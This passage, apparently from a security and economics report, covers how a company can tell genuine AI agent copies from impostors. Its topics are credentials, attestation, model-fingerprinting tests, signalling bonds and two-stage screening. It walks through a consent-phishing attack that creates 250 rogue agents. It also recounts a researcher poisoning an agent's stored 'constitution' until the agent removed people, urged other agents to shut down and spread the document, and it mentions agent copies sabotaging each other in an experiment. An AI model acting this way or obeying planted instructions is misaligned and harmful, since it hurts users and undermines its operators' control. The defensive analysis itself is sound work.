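A copy with a valid key may still be doing something that nobody authorised. A delegation credential is a signed statement from someone authorised to assign the agent's work. It names the agent, lists what the agent may do and for whom, and sets an expiry date. Before acting on a request, a service checks who signed the credential, confirms that the agent has the key named in it, and compares the request with the list. Many systems instead use simpler access tokens that work for whoever presents them, so a thief can use a copied token without a key.

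People often grant such authority through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard. A program requests permissions, the user sees them on a consent screen, and the server issues an access token if the user approves. This takes almost no computation, but its security depends on the user understanding the request.

Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes an attack on that consent step in Entra Agent ID, and Antipov's *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (2026) explains how it works. The attacker creates a blueprint in their own cloud account and sends someone at the target company a link to Microsoft's genuine consent screen. If that person approves, Microsoft's system adds an object representing the blueprint to the company's account and automatically gives it the right to create agent identities. The attacker also needs the company's account ID and the details of an employee to name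 as responsible for the agents, but can find both without breaking in.

The attacker can then use the blueprint's secret to create agents inside the company's account, up to 250 from a single approval. The new agents can inherit permissions the attacker requested in advance. In Proofpoint's experiment, the agents could read information about the company's users and groups. Microsoft's tools did not show the permissions these agents had inherited from a user.

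Every credential is valid and someone at the company approved the blueprint, so the attacker does not have to steal a password, forge a signature or build a fake website. The missing safeguards are a check on who owns the blueprint and a clear warning that approval lets its owner create more agents. Proofpoint recommends restricting who can approve outside blueprints and monitoring the logs for new agents. Antipov reports no evidence that anyone has used the technique in a real attack.

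If an attacker added 250 such agents to the company's 10,000 copies, impostors would make up 2.4% of the total. Assuming that rejecting a genuine copy is as bad as accepting an impostor, the likelihood ratio required to reject an agent would fall from 9,999 to 40. A detector still set for one impostor in 10,000 would be far too lenient. But 250 new identities should be easy to notice in a log, probably long before the agents' behavior revealed them.

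Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues note that its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. Meanwhile, companies are adapting systems designed for people and ordinary software. Proofpoint points out that Microsoft's agent identities closely follow its older model for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways.

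Agents from different companies can identify themselves through the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its provider, its skills and where to reach it. The provider can sign the card, which lets others confirm who published it and that nobody has changed it since. An outsider can also sign a card with its own key, so the recipient needs a list of trusted signers. Even a trusted signature does not establish that the description is true or that the agent answering is the one described, so the recipient also needs to check the agent separately.

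### The software behind the identity

A stolen key works equally well in any program, so the company can use hardware attestation to find out which program is using it. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the program loads, the processor computes a hash, a short number that would almost certainly be different if anyone had changed the program. The program can hash the model's weights in the same way. The processor then uses a key that the manufacturer built in to sign the hashes and a new random number from the detector. The detector checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved program and weights.

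In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of this protection by running a small language model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it.

| Requests at once | Measure | Without protection | With protection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delay before the first word | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| 1 | Output per second | 117 tokens | 99 tokens | 15% |
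| 64 | Delay before the first word | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| 64 | Output per second | 971 tokens | 943 tokens | 3% |

(Tokens are the words or parts of words in which a model writes.) A large deployment usually handles many requests at once, so the 3% loss is the most relevant figure. At that rate, the company would need about 300 more copies to do the same work as 10,000 unprotected ones. The loss may differ for models too large for a single processor.

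Cai and colleagues consider attestation the most robust defence against model substitution, but it requires suitable hardware and the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The detector also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and know the correct hash. A company with its own servers can compute the hash itself, but it has to update its list of approved hashes with each software release, or every updated copy will trigger a false alarm.

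Attestation must be tied to the agent's messages. Otherwise, an outsider could forward the detector's random number to a genuine copy and return the copy's answer as its own. To prevent this, the protected program can create its signing key inside the isolated area and include the public key in the statement that the processor signs. Any message signed with that key must then have come from the attested program, unless someone has broken the protection.

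The company also has to decide what to attest. An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. If the company attests only the server that runs the model, an outsider that gains access to that server can pass, because its answers come from the right model. Attesting the surrounding program and the standing instructions prevents this. It also exposes some genuine copies that have been tampered with, since new weights or rewritten instructions change the hash. But the hash can't cover the web pages and emails a copy will read later, because nobody knows their contents in advance.

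### The model behind the answers

A company that uses another firm's servers may have no access to attestation. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only a fixed user interface and have to check the model afterwards. They need evidence from the text the model produces. Researchers developed most text-based tests to catch providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but the tests can also expose an outsider running the wrong model.

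Asking a model what it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues asked several models about their identity 500 times each. The models could often name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. The test also failed in most cases when models were instructed to claim to be Meta's Llama.

A trained classifier can do better, because models differ in style. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work that told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same series with about 80%. When they tried to tell models from their compressed versions, which store each weight with fewer digits, accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. A small change to a copy's weights might be equally hard to detect from its writing.

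*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested services that resell access to well-known models. It used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that asks specially designed questions and compares the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints tested (each one a model offered by a particular reseller), the answers matched a different model more closely than the advertised one. One endpoint sold as GPT-5, for example, resembled a much smaller open model.

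To measure the method's errors, they also built three honest endpoints and three that secretly used another model. Fingerprinting had a false alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. A second method, which tests whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution, had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

At those error rates, a failed fingerprint test has a likelihood ratio of about 32. In a market where nearly half the endpoints fail, more than 95% of the failures should be real. But if the company tested 10,000 agents with one outsider among them, it would get about 300 false alarms, and each flagged agent would have about a 1 in 317 chance of being the outsider.

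Passing the fingerprint test doesn't guarantee normal behaviour either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, but it answered about 37% of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers were running the genuine model but had reduced or disabled its reasoning to save money.

An impostor can use the genuine model for most of its answers. Cai and colleagues found that the distribution test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model. An impostor that recognises the test questions can send only those to the genuine model and answer everything else itself. Test questions should therefore look like ordinary work.

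*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is a more sensitive test for such mixtures. It runs the advertised model over each answer and measures how surprising the words are, where a word's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Each answer then receives a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Honest providers use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly words are chosen. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas an occasional substitute produces a few unusually high scores. The test therefore first finds the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold based on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

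Across 26 honest endpoints, the test's false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The next table shows how often the test detected a substitute that supplied 10% of the answers, using 200 requests and Qwen3.8-27B as the advertised model.

| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same series | 83% | 99% |
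| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The more closely the substitute resembled the advertised model, the harder it was to detect. The difference between the last two rows suggests that a provider's settings can also hide a substitution. Doubling the number of requests didn't help for the developer's version with longer answers. Even when a quarter of the answers there came from the substitute, the test detected it only 7% of the time.

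The 200 requests in one test cost less than $0.16, and the test also needs two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. Testing 10,000 agents would cost up to $1,600 in requests and take between 330 and 1,330 processor-hours. At the highest measured false alarm rate, it would flag about 690 genuine copies. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, so most customers of the leading AI companies could not run the test.

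The published tests covered substitution rates of up to 25%, but a spoofed agent might use another model for all its answers. That should provide more evidence of substitution, though the temperature adjustment could hide some of the difference if all the answers shifted together. If the outsider runs the same model as the company, a test that identifies models can't detect the spoofed agent.

### Recomputing the answers

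If the detector has the model and the full input, it can run the model again and compare its output with the agent's. The words often don't match, even when the agent is a genuine copy. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same input, run 1,000 times, produced 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most probable next word. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Occasionally the difference is enough to change a word, and the rest of the text then diverges.

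*LLM-42* (2026) reports that two popular serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted methods that keep the order of operations the same regardless of how busy the server is. A detector with the same hardware and software can then require an exact match, but many deployments use several kinds of processor.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method called Token-DiFR that tolerates small numerical differences. It uses the random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices the software makes. For each possible next word, the software computes

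total = model's score + temperature × random number

and writes the word with the highest total. A detector that knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, compute its own totals, and measure how far the word that the copy wrote falls short of the highest one.

Suppose the temperature is 1, the model scores "send" at 2.0 and "delete" at 1.5, and the random numbers added to these scores are 0.3 and 0.9. The totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the copy writes "delete". Because of rounding, the detector might compute 2.31 and 2.39, but it would still choose "delete", and the gap would be zero. If the copy had written "send", the gap would be 0.08, which rounding might explain. If it had written a word with a total of −3, the gap would be 5.39, far too large for rounding to explain.

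In the experiments, more than 98% of the words matched exactly when the provider was honest. Averaging the gaps distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect, and the smallest were sometimes hard to separate from ordinary differences between processors.

The copy does no extra work, but for a full check the detector has to process all of the copy's text. Processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the model can process many words at once. A full check therefore uses roughly 20% to 33% as much computing as the original work, and checking a random 1% of the text uses about 0.2% to 0.3%.

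The seed could also expose an outsider that runs the same model. If the company gave each copy a secret seed, an outsider without it would make different random choices, so its words would often not match those the seed would produce. Karvonen and colleagues could detect wrong seeds within about 100 to 500 tokens, though they tested them only as a configuration error. An outsider that stole the seed would pass, as it would with a stolen key.

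Another version of the method compares a compressed record of the model's activations and needs only two tokens to detect that a model has been heavily compressed. However, an outsider could write any text, run the genuine model over it, and submit the resulting activations. The record would match even though the model hadn't generated the text. The version based on seeds is therefore better for detecting a spoofed agent.

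In principle, a cryptographic proof could show that the right model did the computation without the detector having to repeat it. For a model with 13 billion weights, one such system takes 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each step. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving.

### Why a turned copy passes

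A genuine copy that has read malicious instructions still has its own key and valid permissions, and still runs the approved software with the original weights. Recomputing its output has the same weakness as an exact replay, because the input includes the malicious text. The table compares this case with others and assumes that the company attests the whole agent program and uses secret seeds.

| Check | Outsider running another model | Outsider running the same model | Copy with altered weights | Copy turned by its inputs |
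|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Fails unless it stole a key | Fails unless it stole a key | Passes | Passes |
| Delegation credential | Fails unless someone approved it | Fails unless someone approved it | Passes | Passes |
| Hardware attestation | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Statistical test of text | Usually fails | Passes | Depends on the change | Passes |
| Recomputation | Fails | Fails | Fails, given enough text | Passes |

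Shapira and colleagues documented a copy of this kind. A researcher who did not own the agent persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. The agent saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions, presented as the customs of invented holidays. The agent refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server, and, without being asked, shared the document with other agents.

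Checking the agent's identity would not have helped, because no outsider was posing as the agent. The company could instead check the source of its copies' instructions, for instance by requiring the owner's signature on any document a copy treats as a standing rule. A signature requirement would have blocked the researcher's later edits. But a language model processes rules and ordinary material as the same kind of text, so an unsigned web page can still influence it.

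The copies that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment were also genuine. Signatures would have made it harder for them to disguise their programs, but their orders would still have conflicted. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. None of the models had a better identity system than the others, so the difference came from how they handled the conflict.

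Passing an identity check is no evidence that a copy is still cooperative, because a turned copy is as likely to pass as a cooperative one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the detector's running total for that copy should stay the same. If the company trusts verified copies and so monitors them less, the check could even help the defector.

Removing outsiders also raises the best threshold for the behavior detector. Suppose that six of the 10,000 agents are impostors, five of them outsiders and one a turned copy. If rejecting a cooperative copy is as bad as accepting an impostor, the detector should reject an agent at a likelihood ratio of about 1,666. Once identity checks have removed the five outsiders, that threshold rises to 9,994, because only one impostor remains among the 9,994 cooperative copies.

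Recomputation can still help explain why that copy defected. If the copy had read something missing from its log, the detector would be working from a different input, and its recomputed text would probably diverge from what the copy wrote. A close match over a long text therefore suggests that the log contains everything that influenced the copy, including whatever made it defect. Somebody still has to recognise the harmful text among everything else the copy read.

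## When do costly signals separate honest agents from impostors?

A genuine copy that has turned against the company passes every identity check. The company could instead require a costly signal, such as a fee, a long computation or a deposit. The signal separates honest agents from impostors when honest agents are better off sending it and impostors are better off not sending it.

### Education as a signal

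*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out the theory for employers, who can't observe how productive an applicant will be. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2, counting effort as well as money.

Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then get either y* units or none, since any other amount brings costs without a higher wage. The less productive group skips education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the more productive group gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

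1 < y* < 2

The applicants then sort themselves by education, and the employer's experience confirms its belief that educated workers are more productive. If education cost both groups the same, all applicants would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Even a signal that separates honest senders from impostors can leave the honest ones worse off. An employer that ignores education pays everyone the average, which is 2 minus the share of less productive workers. If only one applicant in 10,000 is less productive, that average is 1.9999. When education is used as a signal, productive workers earn 2 but spend at least 0.5 on education to raise their pay by 0.0001. They benefit only if more than half of all applicants are less productive.

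A defecting copy can do far more harm than a poor hire, but a signal is still worthwhile only if it costs less in total than the damage it prevents. If one impostor among 10,000 agents would do $50,000 of damage, that is $5 per agent, so a signal that costs each cooperative agent more than $5 costs more than it saves.

### From handicaps to trade-offs

Biologists reached the same theory less directly. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a handicap that demonstrates the male's quality because it makes survival harder. He later argued that all signals must be wasteful to be reliable, which he called the handicap principle. In 1990 Alan Grafen published a model in which a larger display costs low-quality males more than high-quality males, and concluded that it vindicated Zahavi. The principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals. Casey and colleagues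 still give a version of it, in which a signal deters mimics because it is so costly to imitate.

Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misinterpreted his own model. A low-quality male in the model doesn't exaggerate, because a larger display would reduce his chances of survival by more than it improved his chances of mating. The loss he would suffer by exaggerating keeps him honest, rather than the losses high-quality males incur from their own displays. Penn and Számadó also point out that the model is nearly identical to Spence's.

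Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, show that honest signals can have little or no cost. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but exaggerating is fatal, so every animal signals truthfully. They prove that honest signals can also have almost no cost under less drastic assumptions, as long as the cost of exaggeration rises steeply enough. That isn't always possible. If a chick's begging attracts predators, for instance, the danger may be the same whether or not the chick is hungry, and honest begging then remains costly.

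Differences in benefit can also keep signals honest. If two senders give up the same amount to send a signal but one gains more from the receiver's response, some amounts will be worth giving up only for that sender. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) combines the two cases in a single rule: signals are honest when different types of sender face different trade-offs between what they give up and what they get. Számadó is an author of all three critiques, so they are not independent, but the central point follows from the algebra.

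Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the rule on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a sender of high or low quality chose one of two signals, and a receiver who couldn't see the sender's quality decided whether to hand over a resource. The resource was worth 1,200 forints to any sender, but the receiver earned money only by giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. The researchers varied how much more the stronger signal cost than the weaker one.

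| Extra cost of the stronger signal | Honest signals | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for both types | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 forints for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

They separately varied the price that high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal. Signals were honest 60% of the time when it was costly, 57% when it was free and 59% when it paid the sender, differences that could be due to chance. The result supports the trade-off theory over the handicap principle, but the separation was far from complete. Even when the two types faced different costs, receivers were right only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders used the weaker signal, but so did about a third of high-quality senders. According to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by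 trade-offs rather than costs*, senders and receivers may settle into a partly dishonest pattern even when an honest one is possible.

### Costs that identical copies share

Identical copies are like the students who faced the same extra cost whatever their quality, and whose receivers did no better than chance. A defecting copy has the same abilities and computing budget as the others. If the company makes every copy solve a difficult puzzle before starting a job, the defector solves it just as quickly, and the company pays for the electricity whether the copy is honest or not.

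When the cost is the same for everyone, only a difference in benefit can separate honest agents from defectors. The fee must be higher than the defector's gain and lower than the honest agent's benefit. Suppose a job is worth $50 to an honest agent (or to whoever runs it), while a defector could use the same job to steal $10,000. Any fee that deters the defector would also drive away the honest agents. But if the defector could steal only $20, a fee of $30 would work.

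Charging a fee once per agent instead of once per job helps if honest agents stay longer than defectors. An honest agent that earns $50 a job would recover a fee of just over $10,000 after about 200 jobs, while an outsider that planned a single theft of $10,000 would lose money. The fee doesn't stop a copy from defecting later, because somebody has already paid it by then and defecting doesn't increase it.

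Signalling costs can differ greatly between a genuine copy and an outsider posing as one. A genuine copy can sign a message with its key at almost no cost, while an outsider has to steal the key first. This is close to Lachmann and colleagues' example in which honesty is free and exaggeration is fatal. Approved hardware can have the same effect. Computational puzzles are less useful, because an outsider who lacks computing power can usually rent more, and one who has plenty may solve the puzzle more easily than a genuine copy.

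### One attacker with many identities

A charge is more effective against an attacker who needs many identities. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, examined networks that give the same task to several computers and compare the results as a safeguard. If one attacker secretly controls most of those computers, the comparison gives no protection. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

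Without a trusted authority to certify identities, a network can test whether two participants are distinct only by giving them work that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, it can send each participant a different random number and ask for other numbers that, when hashed together with it, give a result ending in a set number of binary zeros. The participant can find them only by trial and error, so each extra zero doubles the average work, but checking an answer takes a single calculation.

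Douceur proved several limits on tests that require each identity to solve a computational puzzle. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate participant, so an attacker with 500 times that participant's computing power can maintain 500 identities. Even this limit of 500 holds only if the network tests everyone at the same moment. Otherwise, the attacker can reuse the same computers to solve the puzzle for one identity after another and create as many as it likes. A deployment of 10,000 agents would therefore have to interrupt all of them at once for every test.

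Letting accepted agents vouch for new ones makes it easier for impostors to get in. If each newcomer needs three agents to vouch for it, three defecting agents can admit any number of false identities. Even without accomplices, an attacker with no more computing power than the weakest participant could present a different identity to each group of three honest agents, if the groups ran their tests at different times. With 9,999 honest agents, it could obtain 3,333 identities.

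Douceur concludes that large networks need a central authority. A company that issues a key to each of its copies already acts as that authority, so Sybil attacks matter mainly when agents from different companies meet, or when an attacker gains the right to create identities. In the attack on Microsoft's consent system, one careless approval was enough to create 250 agents. Charging $100 per identity would have raised the cost of those agents from almost nothing to $25,000. But an attacker who needed only one agent would have paid $100, while a company with 10,000 honest copies would have paid $1 million.

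Those 10,000 honest copies also look like a Sybil attack to outsiders, because a business partner that counts them as 10,000 independent opinions is hearing from only one company and one model.

### Why proof of work failed against spam

Email is the best-studied case of trying to keep out impostors by requiring extra work from everyone. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for every message, an approach that became known as proof of work. An ordinary user would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer would need enormous computing power to send millions of messages.

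Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They first considered spammers who buy their own computers. Running one cost about $1 a day, and a spammer might want another $1 in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, the puzzle would have to limit each computer to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds.

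The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. The limit was 33 times that, but honest senders' margin fell to about eight times their normal use after allowing for differences in computer speed. Even on the puzzles where speeds differ least, some computers are four times as fast as others, and spammers would buy the fast ones.

The second calculation assumed that spammers solve the puzzles on a million hijacked computers, so they pay nothing for the computing. To keep spam to 1% of legitimate email, each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. That would limit each computer to 250 messages a day, about four times normal legitimate use.

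Honest senders vary more than that. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A margin of eight would have prevented 0.62% of customers from sending some of their usual email, and a margin of four would have prevented 1.56%. Spammers can run their computers all day, while many people switch theirs on only briefly. When usage was measured by the hour, the two limits would have affected 5% and 13% of customers. They concluded that the scheme would be plausible only if attackers had to do many orders of magnitude more work than honest senders could manage.

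The hijacked computers closely resemble turned copies. An attacker who takes over a copy with a malicious web page also gets its share of the company's hardware, so that hardware solves the attacker's puzzles. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork agreed that hijacked computers had made proof of work unusable for email.

Later proposals tried to require more computation from spammers than from honest senders. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen suggested requiring puzzles only for messages that a spam filter considers suspicious. The CircleID article describes a proposal by Camp and Liu to add a reputation system, which relies on the fact that when a computer suddenly starts sending email, the email is spam more than 95% of the time.

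These schemes restore the difference between types that Spence's theory requires, but the difference comes from the filter, since the puzzle alone takes both senders the same amount of work. If the filter flags 90% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages, the average spam message takes 90 times as much work to send as the average legitimate one.

### A bond that defectors are more likely to lose

A forfeitable bond applies this principle to money. Each agent, or someone acting for it, deposits an amount S before the agent starts work. The depositor loses S if the detector finds that the agent defected, and otherwise gets it back.

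Let G be what an impostor gains by defecting and q the chance that the detector catches it. If the impostor keeps its gain even when caught, defecting is worth G − qS on average. The bond therefore deters it when S > G/q. Let B be an honest agent's benefit from taking part and f the chance that the detector wrongly penalises it. Taking part is then worth B − fS, so the honest agent stays only if S < B/f. A bond can meet both conditions when

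G/q < S < B/f

Such a bond exists only if

q/f > G/B

The left side is the likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict. The table gives an example with a $10,000 theft, a $50 benefit, and a detector that catches half of all defectors.

| | f = 0.001 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bond that deters the impostor | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Largest bond an honest agent would accept | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Likelihood ratio of a guilty verdict (needs to exceed 200) | 500 | 50 |
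| Is a bond possible? | Yes | No |

If one in 1,000 honest agents is wrongly penalized, any bond between $20,000 and $50,000 deters the thief while keeping the job worthwhile for honest agents. No bond does both when the rate is one in 100, because a bond large enough to deter the thief would cost an honest agent $200 on average for a job worth $50. Raising the bond doesn't help, because it increases the honest agent's expected loss in the same proportion as the thief's.

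Several detectors described earlier would be too inaccurate to use with a bond. The next table shows the largest gain a bond could deter with each detector, assuming an honest agent's benefit is $50 and using the measured hit and false alarm rates as q and f.

| Detector | q | f | q/f | Largest gain a bond can deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, reading one message | 84% | 11% | 8 | $380 |
| Gemini at chess, with ten examples | 99.6% | 6.4% | 16 | $780 |
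| Fingerprinting of the underlying model | 95% | 3% | 32 | $1,600 |
| Small chess detector, one turn | 34% | 0.03% | 1,080 | $54,000 |
| Small chess detector, 20 turns | 89% | 0.63% | 142 | $7,100 |

The last two rows concern the same detector. If one bond covers 20 turns, an honest agent can lose it on any of them, so f rises about twentyfold if false alarms are independent, while q cannot rise above 100%. A company that uses bonds should therefore not confiscate one because of a single flag. It could use a cheap detector to select cases and have a person examine the evidence before anyone loses money. The one-turn figure is also uncertain. At the highest plausible false alarm rate, 0.17%, the ratio would be 200, just too low to deter the $10,000 theft.

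The condition is easier to meet if the company can recover the stolen money when it catches the impostor, for instance by holding payments until it has checked the work. The impostor then gains G only when it escapes, so a bond above G(1 − q)/q deters it. In the example, this halves the smallest effective bond to $10,000. With f = 0.01, no bond works at q = 0.5, but one can work if the detector catches more than two thirds of defectors.

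A bond costs more the longer harm takes to come to light. If it takes a month, the company has to hold the bond for a month. At 5% interest a year, tying up $20,000 for 30 days costs about $82, more than the $50 job is worth. One bond could cover a month of jobs, but then an impostor could defect on several of them and lose only one bond.

Lachmann and colleagues discuss a similar use of penalties in male sparrows, whose black bibs indicate how well they fight. A large bib takes little effort to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. This works because a rival can test the claim by starting a fight. A peahen can't check a male's genetic quality before choosing him, so she has to rely on a signal that is itself harder for a low-quality male to produce. Penalties have the same weakness in sparrows as in the bond formula, because honest birds get into harmful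 fights too if others often misread their bibs.

A bond therefore suits claims the company can check later, such as whether an agent ran a test. A promise never to leak data is harder to enforce, because the company may never discover a leak, so q may be close to zero.

### Who loses the money

The formula assumes that whoever decides to defect also loses the bond. This is true of an outsider who deposits its own money, so the bond lets the company penalise anonymous attackers, who had nothing to lose by being caught in Fearon's game.

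When an attacker uses a malicious web page to make a genuine copy defect, the attacker gets the $10,000 and the copy's operator loses the bond. The attacker's expected loss is zero, however large the bond is. A rival could even make a copy defect just so that its operator forfeits the bond.

A copy that defects because of its own tendencies has no money to lose either. The bond could influence it only if it knew about the bond and took the operator's loss into account when acting. A copy that gave weight to its operator's interests might be less likely to defect anyway. The company could instead threaten to shut the copy down, but this would work only if the copy acted to avoid being shut down, and that tendency would make it harder to control.

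A bond can still give the operator a reason to prevent defection, since the operator chooses the model, its instructions and what it may read. But when defectors are rare, most of the penalties fall on honest copies. Suppose an operator deposits $25,000 for each of 10,000 copies, one of which defects. The defector is caught with probability q = 0.5, and each honest copy is wrongly flagged with probability f = 0.001. On average, the operator would lose about ten bonds, or $250,000, to false alarms and $12,500 to the defector. Halving the false alarms would save it ten times as much as eliminating defection, so it would have a stronger incentive to make its copies look innocent than to make them safe.

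If the party that holds the bonds keeps forfeited money, it gains $25,000 from each false accusation, so f may rise. A neutral party should therefore judge the evidence, or the forfeited money should go to someone with no say in the verdict.

Reputation can replace some of the deposit, because an agent that loses its reputation also loses future work. At $50 a job, an agent needs about 400 future jobs to have as much at stake as with a $20,000 bond, and that stake shrinks as the agent nears the end of its service. The operator bears most of this loss too, and if all 10,000 copies trade under the operator's name, one defector can damage the reputation of the rest.

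### When convincing deception becomes cheap

Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday (2026) argue in *The End of Trust* that much of everyday security depended on the effort needed to deceive someone convincingly, and that AI has removed the need for that effort. Attackers once had to research the victim, create a plausible identity and spend hours in conversation, so they could do this only for a few valuable targets. Mass fraud was cheap but crude, and people could learn to recognise it. AI agents can now tailor a deception to each of thousands of victims, and Zafar and colleagues expect the cost per victim to approach zero.

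The main example is the "Infinite Impostor", an agent that secretly places itself between two people who trust each other and imitates each to the other. It might copy a landlord's profile and a tenant's, pass messages between the two people, and collect the deposit. Neither has much reason to be suspicious, because the landlord and the tenant are both real. The same could happen between two colleagues, or between two AI agents that know each other only by name and style.

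The paper presents an argument without an experiment, and the statistics it cites don't measure how much fraud AI causes. The FBI recorded $16 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Reported American losses to job and employment-agency scams rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024. Both totals include fraud committed without AI. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches looked at AI more specifically and found that AI-assisted social engineering had roughly doubled in two years. The paper's economic reasoning doesn't depend on these figures. In Spence's terms, a fluent, well-researched message was informative because it took an impostor much more effort than an honest sender. If both can now produce one with almost no effort, the message no longer distinguishes them.

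Convincing imitation doesn't defeat every identity signal, although Zafar and colleagues conclude that trust based on identity is no longer defensible. Imitating a copy's messages perfectly doesn't give an impostor the copy's signing key, and an agent that inserts itself between two copies can't alter their signed messages undetected if each already has the other's public key. Stealing keys may also be getting easier, since attackers already use AI tools to search for leaked secrets, but it remains a separate task from writing convincing messages.

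The argument about reputation is stronger. AI agents can maintain false identities for months and build up believable histories, so a long record is weaker evidence of honesty than it used to be. An impostor whose record comes from real work still loses something valuable when the company exposes the impostor, but a record made up of praise between one attacker's false identities takes little effort to create and is easy to replace.

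When deception takes less effort, the effect on an attacker's decision depends on what else the attacker could lose. In the earlier example of Fearon's game with a $10,000 prize, if the impostor's effort falls from $1,000 to zero, the company has to inspect 40% of its agents instead of 36%, and the share of impostors stays the same. The effect is larger for an anonymous attacker who faces no penalty. Such an attacker gained $5,000 on average even when sure to be inspected, so $6,000 of effort would have deterred it, but it will attack if deception takes almost no effort. A bond of more than $10,000 would deter it again, provided that the attacker has to deposit its own money and false alarms are rare enough for honest agents to accept the terms.

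Small thefts also become worthwhile when deception takes little effort. Zafar and colleagues mention application fees and small deposits, which used to bring in too little to justify a carefully tailored approach. These thefts are the easiest to deter with a simple charge, such as the $30 fee in the example of the $20 theft.

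## How should a large deployment spend its checks, and can it tolerate a defector it never finds?

A deposit does not deter a copy that defects because of a flaw or a malicious web page, so the company still has to look for that copy. It can't closely examine all 10,000 copies every day, and even a close examination sometimes misses a defector. The company therefore has to decide where to use its checks and how much harm an undetected defector should be able to do.

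### A cheap test for all, a costly one for a few

In two-stage screening, the company runs a cheap test on every copy and a costly one only on the copies the cheap test flags. Suppose the cheap test costs 10 cents per copy and flags 99% of impostors and 1% of cooperative copies. In the costly test, a person reads a copy's full log, which costs $50 per copy. The reader recognises 95% of impostors and wrongly condemns one cooperative copy in 1,000.

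| Method | Cost per sweep | Chance of catching the impostor | Cooperative copies condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test only | $1,000 | 99% | 100 |
| Costly test only | $500,000 | 95% | 10 |
| Both in turn | About $6,000 | 94% | 0.1 |

Anthropic searched its transcripts for serious incidents in a similar way.

Adding a second stage lowers the best threshold for the first, because a false alarm there costs only $50 of reading time. If the impostor would do $50,000 of damage, sending it to the reader saves $47,500 on average, so the company should send any copy whose likelihood ratio exceeds about 10 (9,999 × 50 / 47,500). Setting the threshold much higher would be a mistake, because the reader never sees an impostor that passes the first stage.

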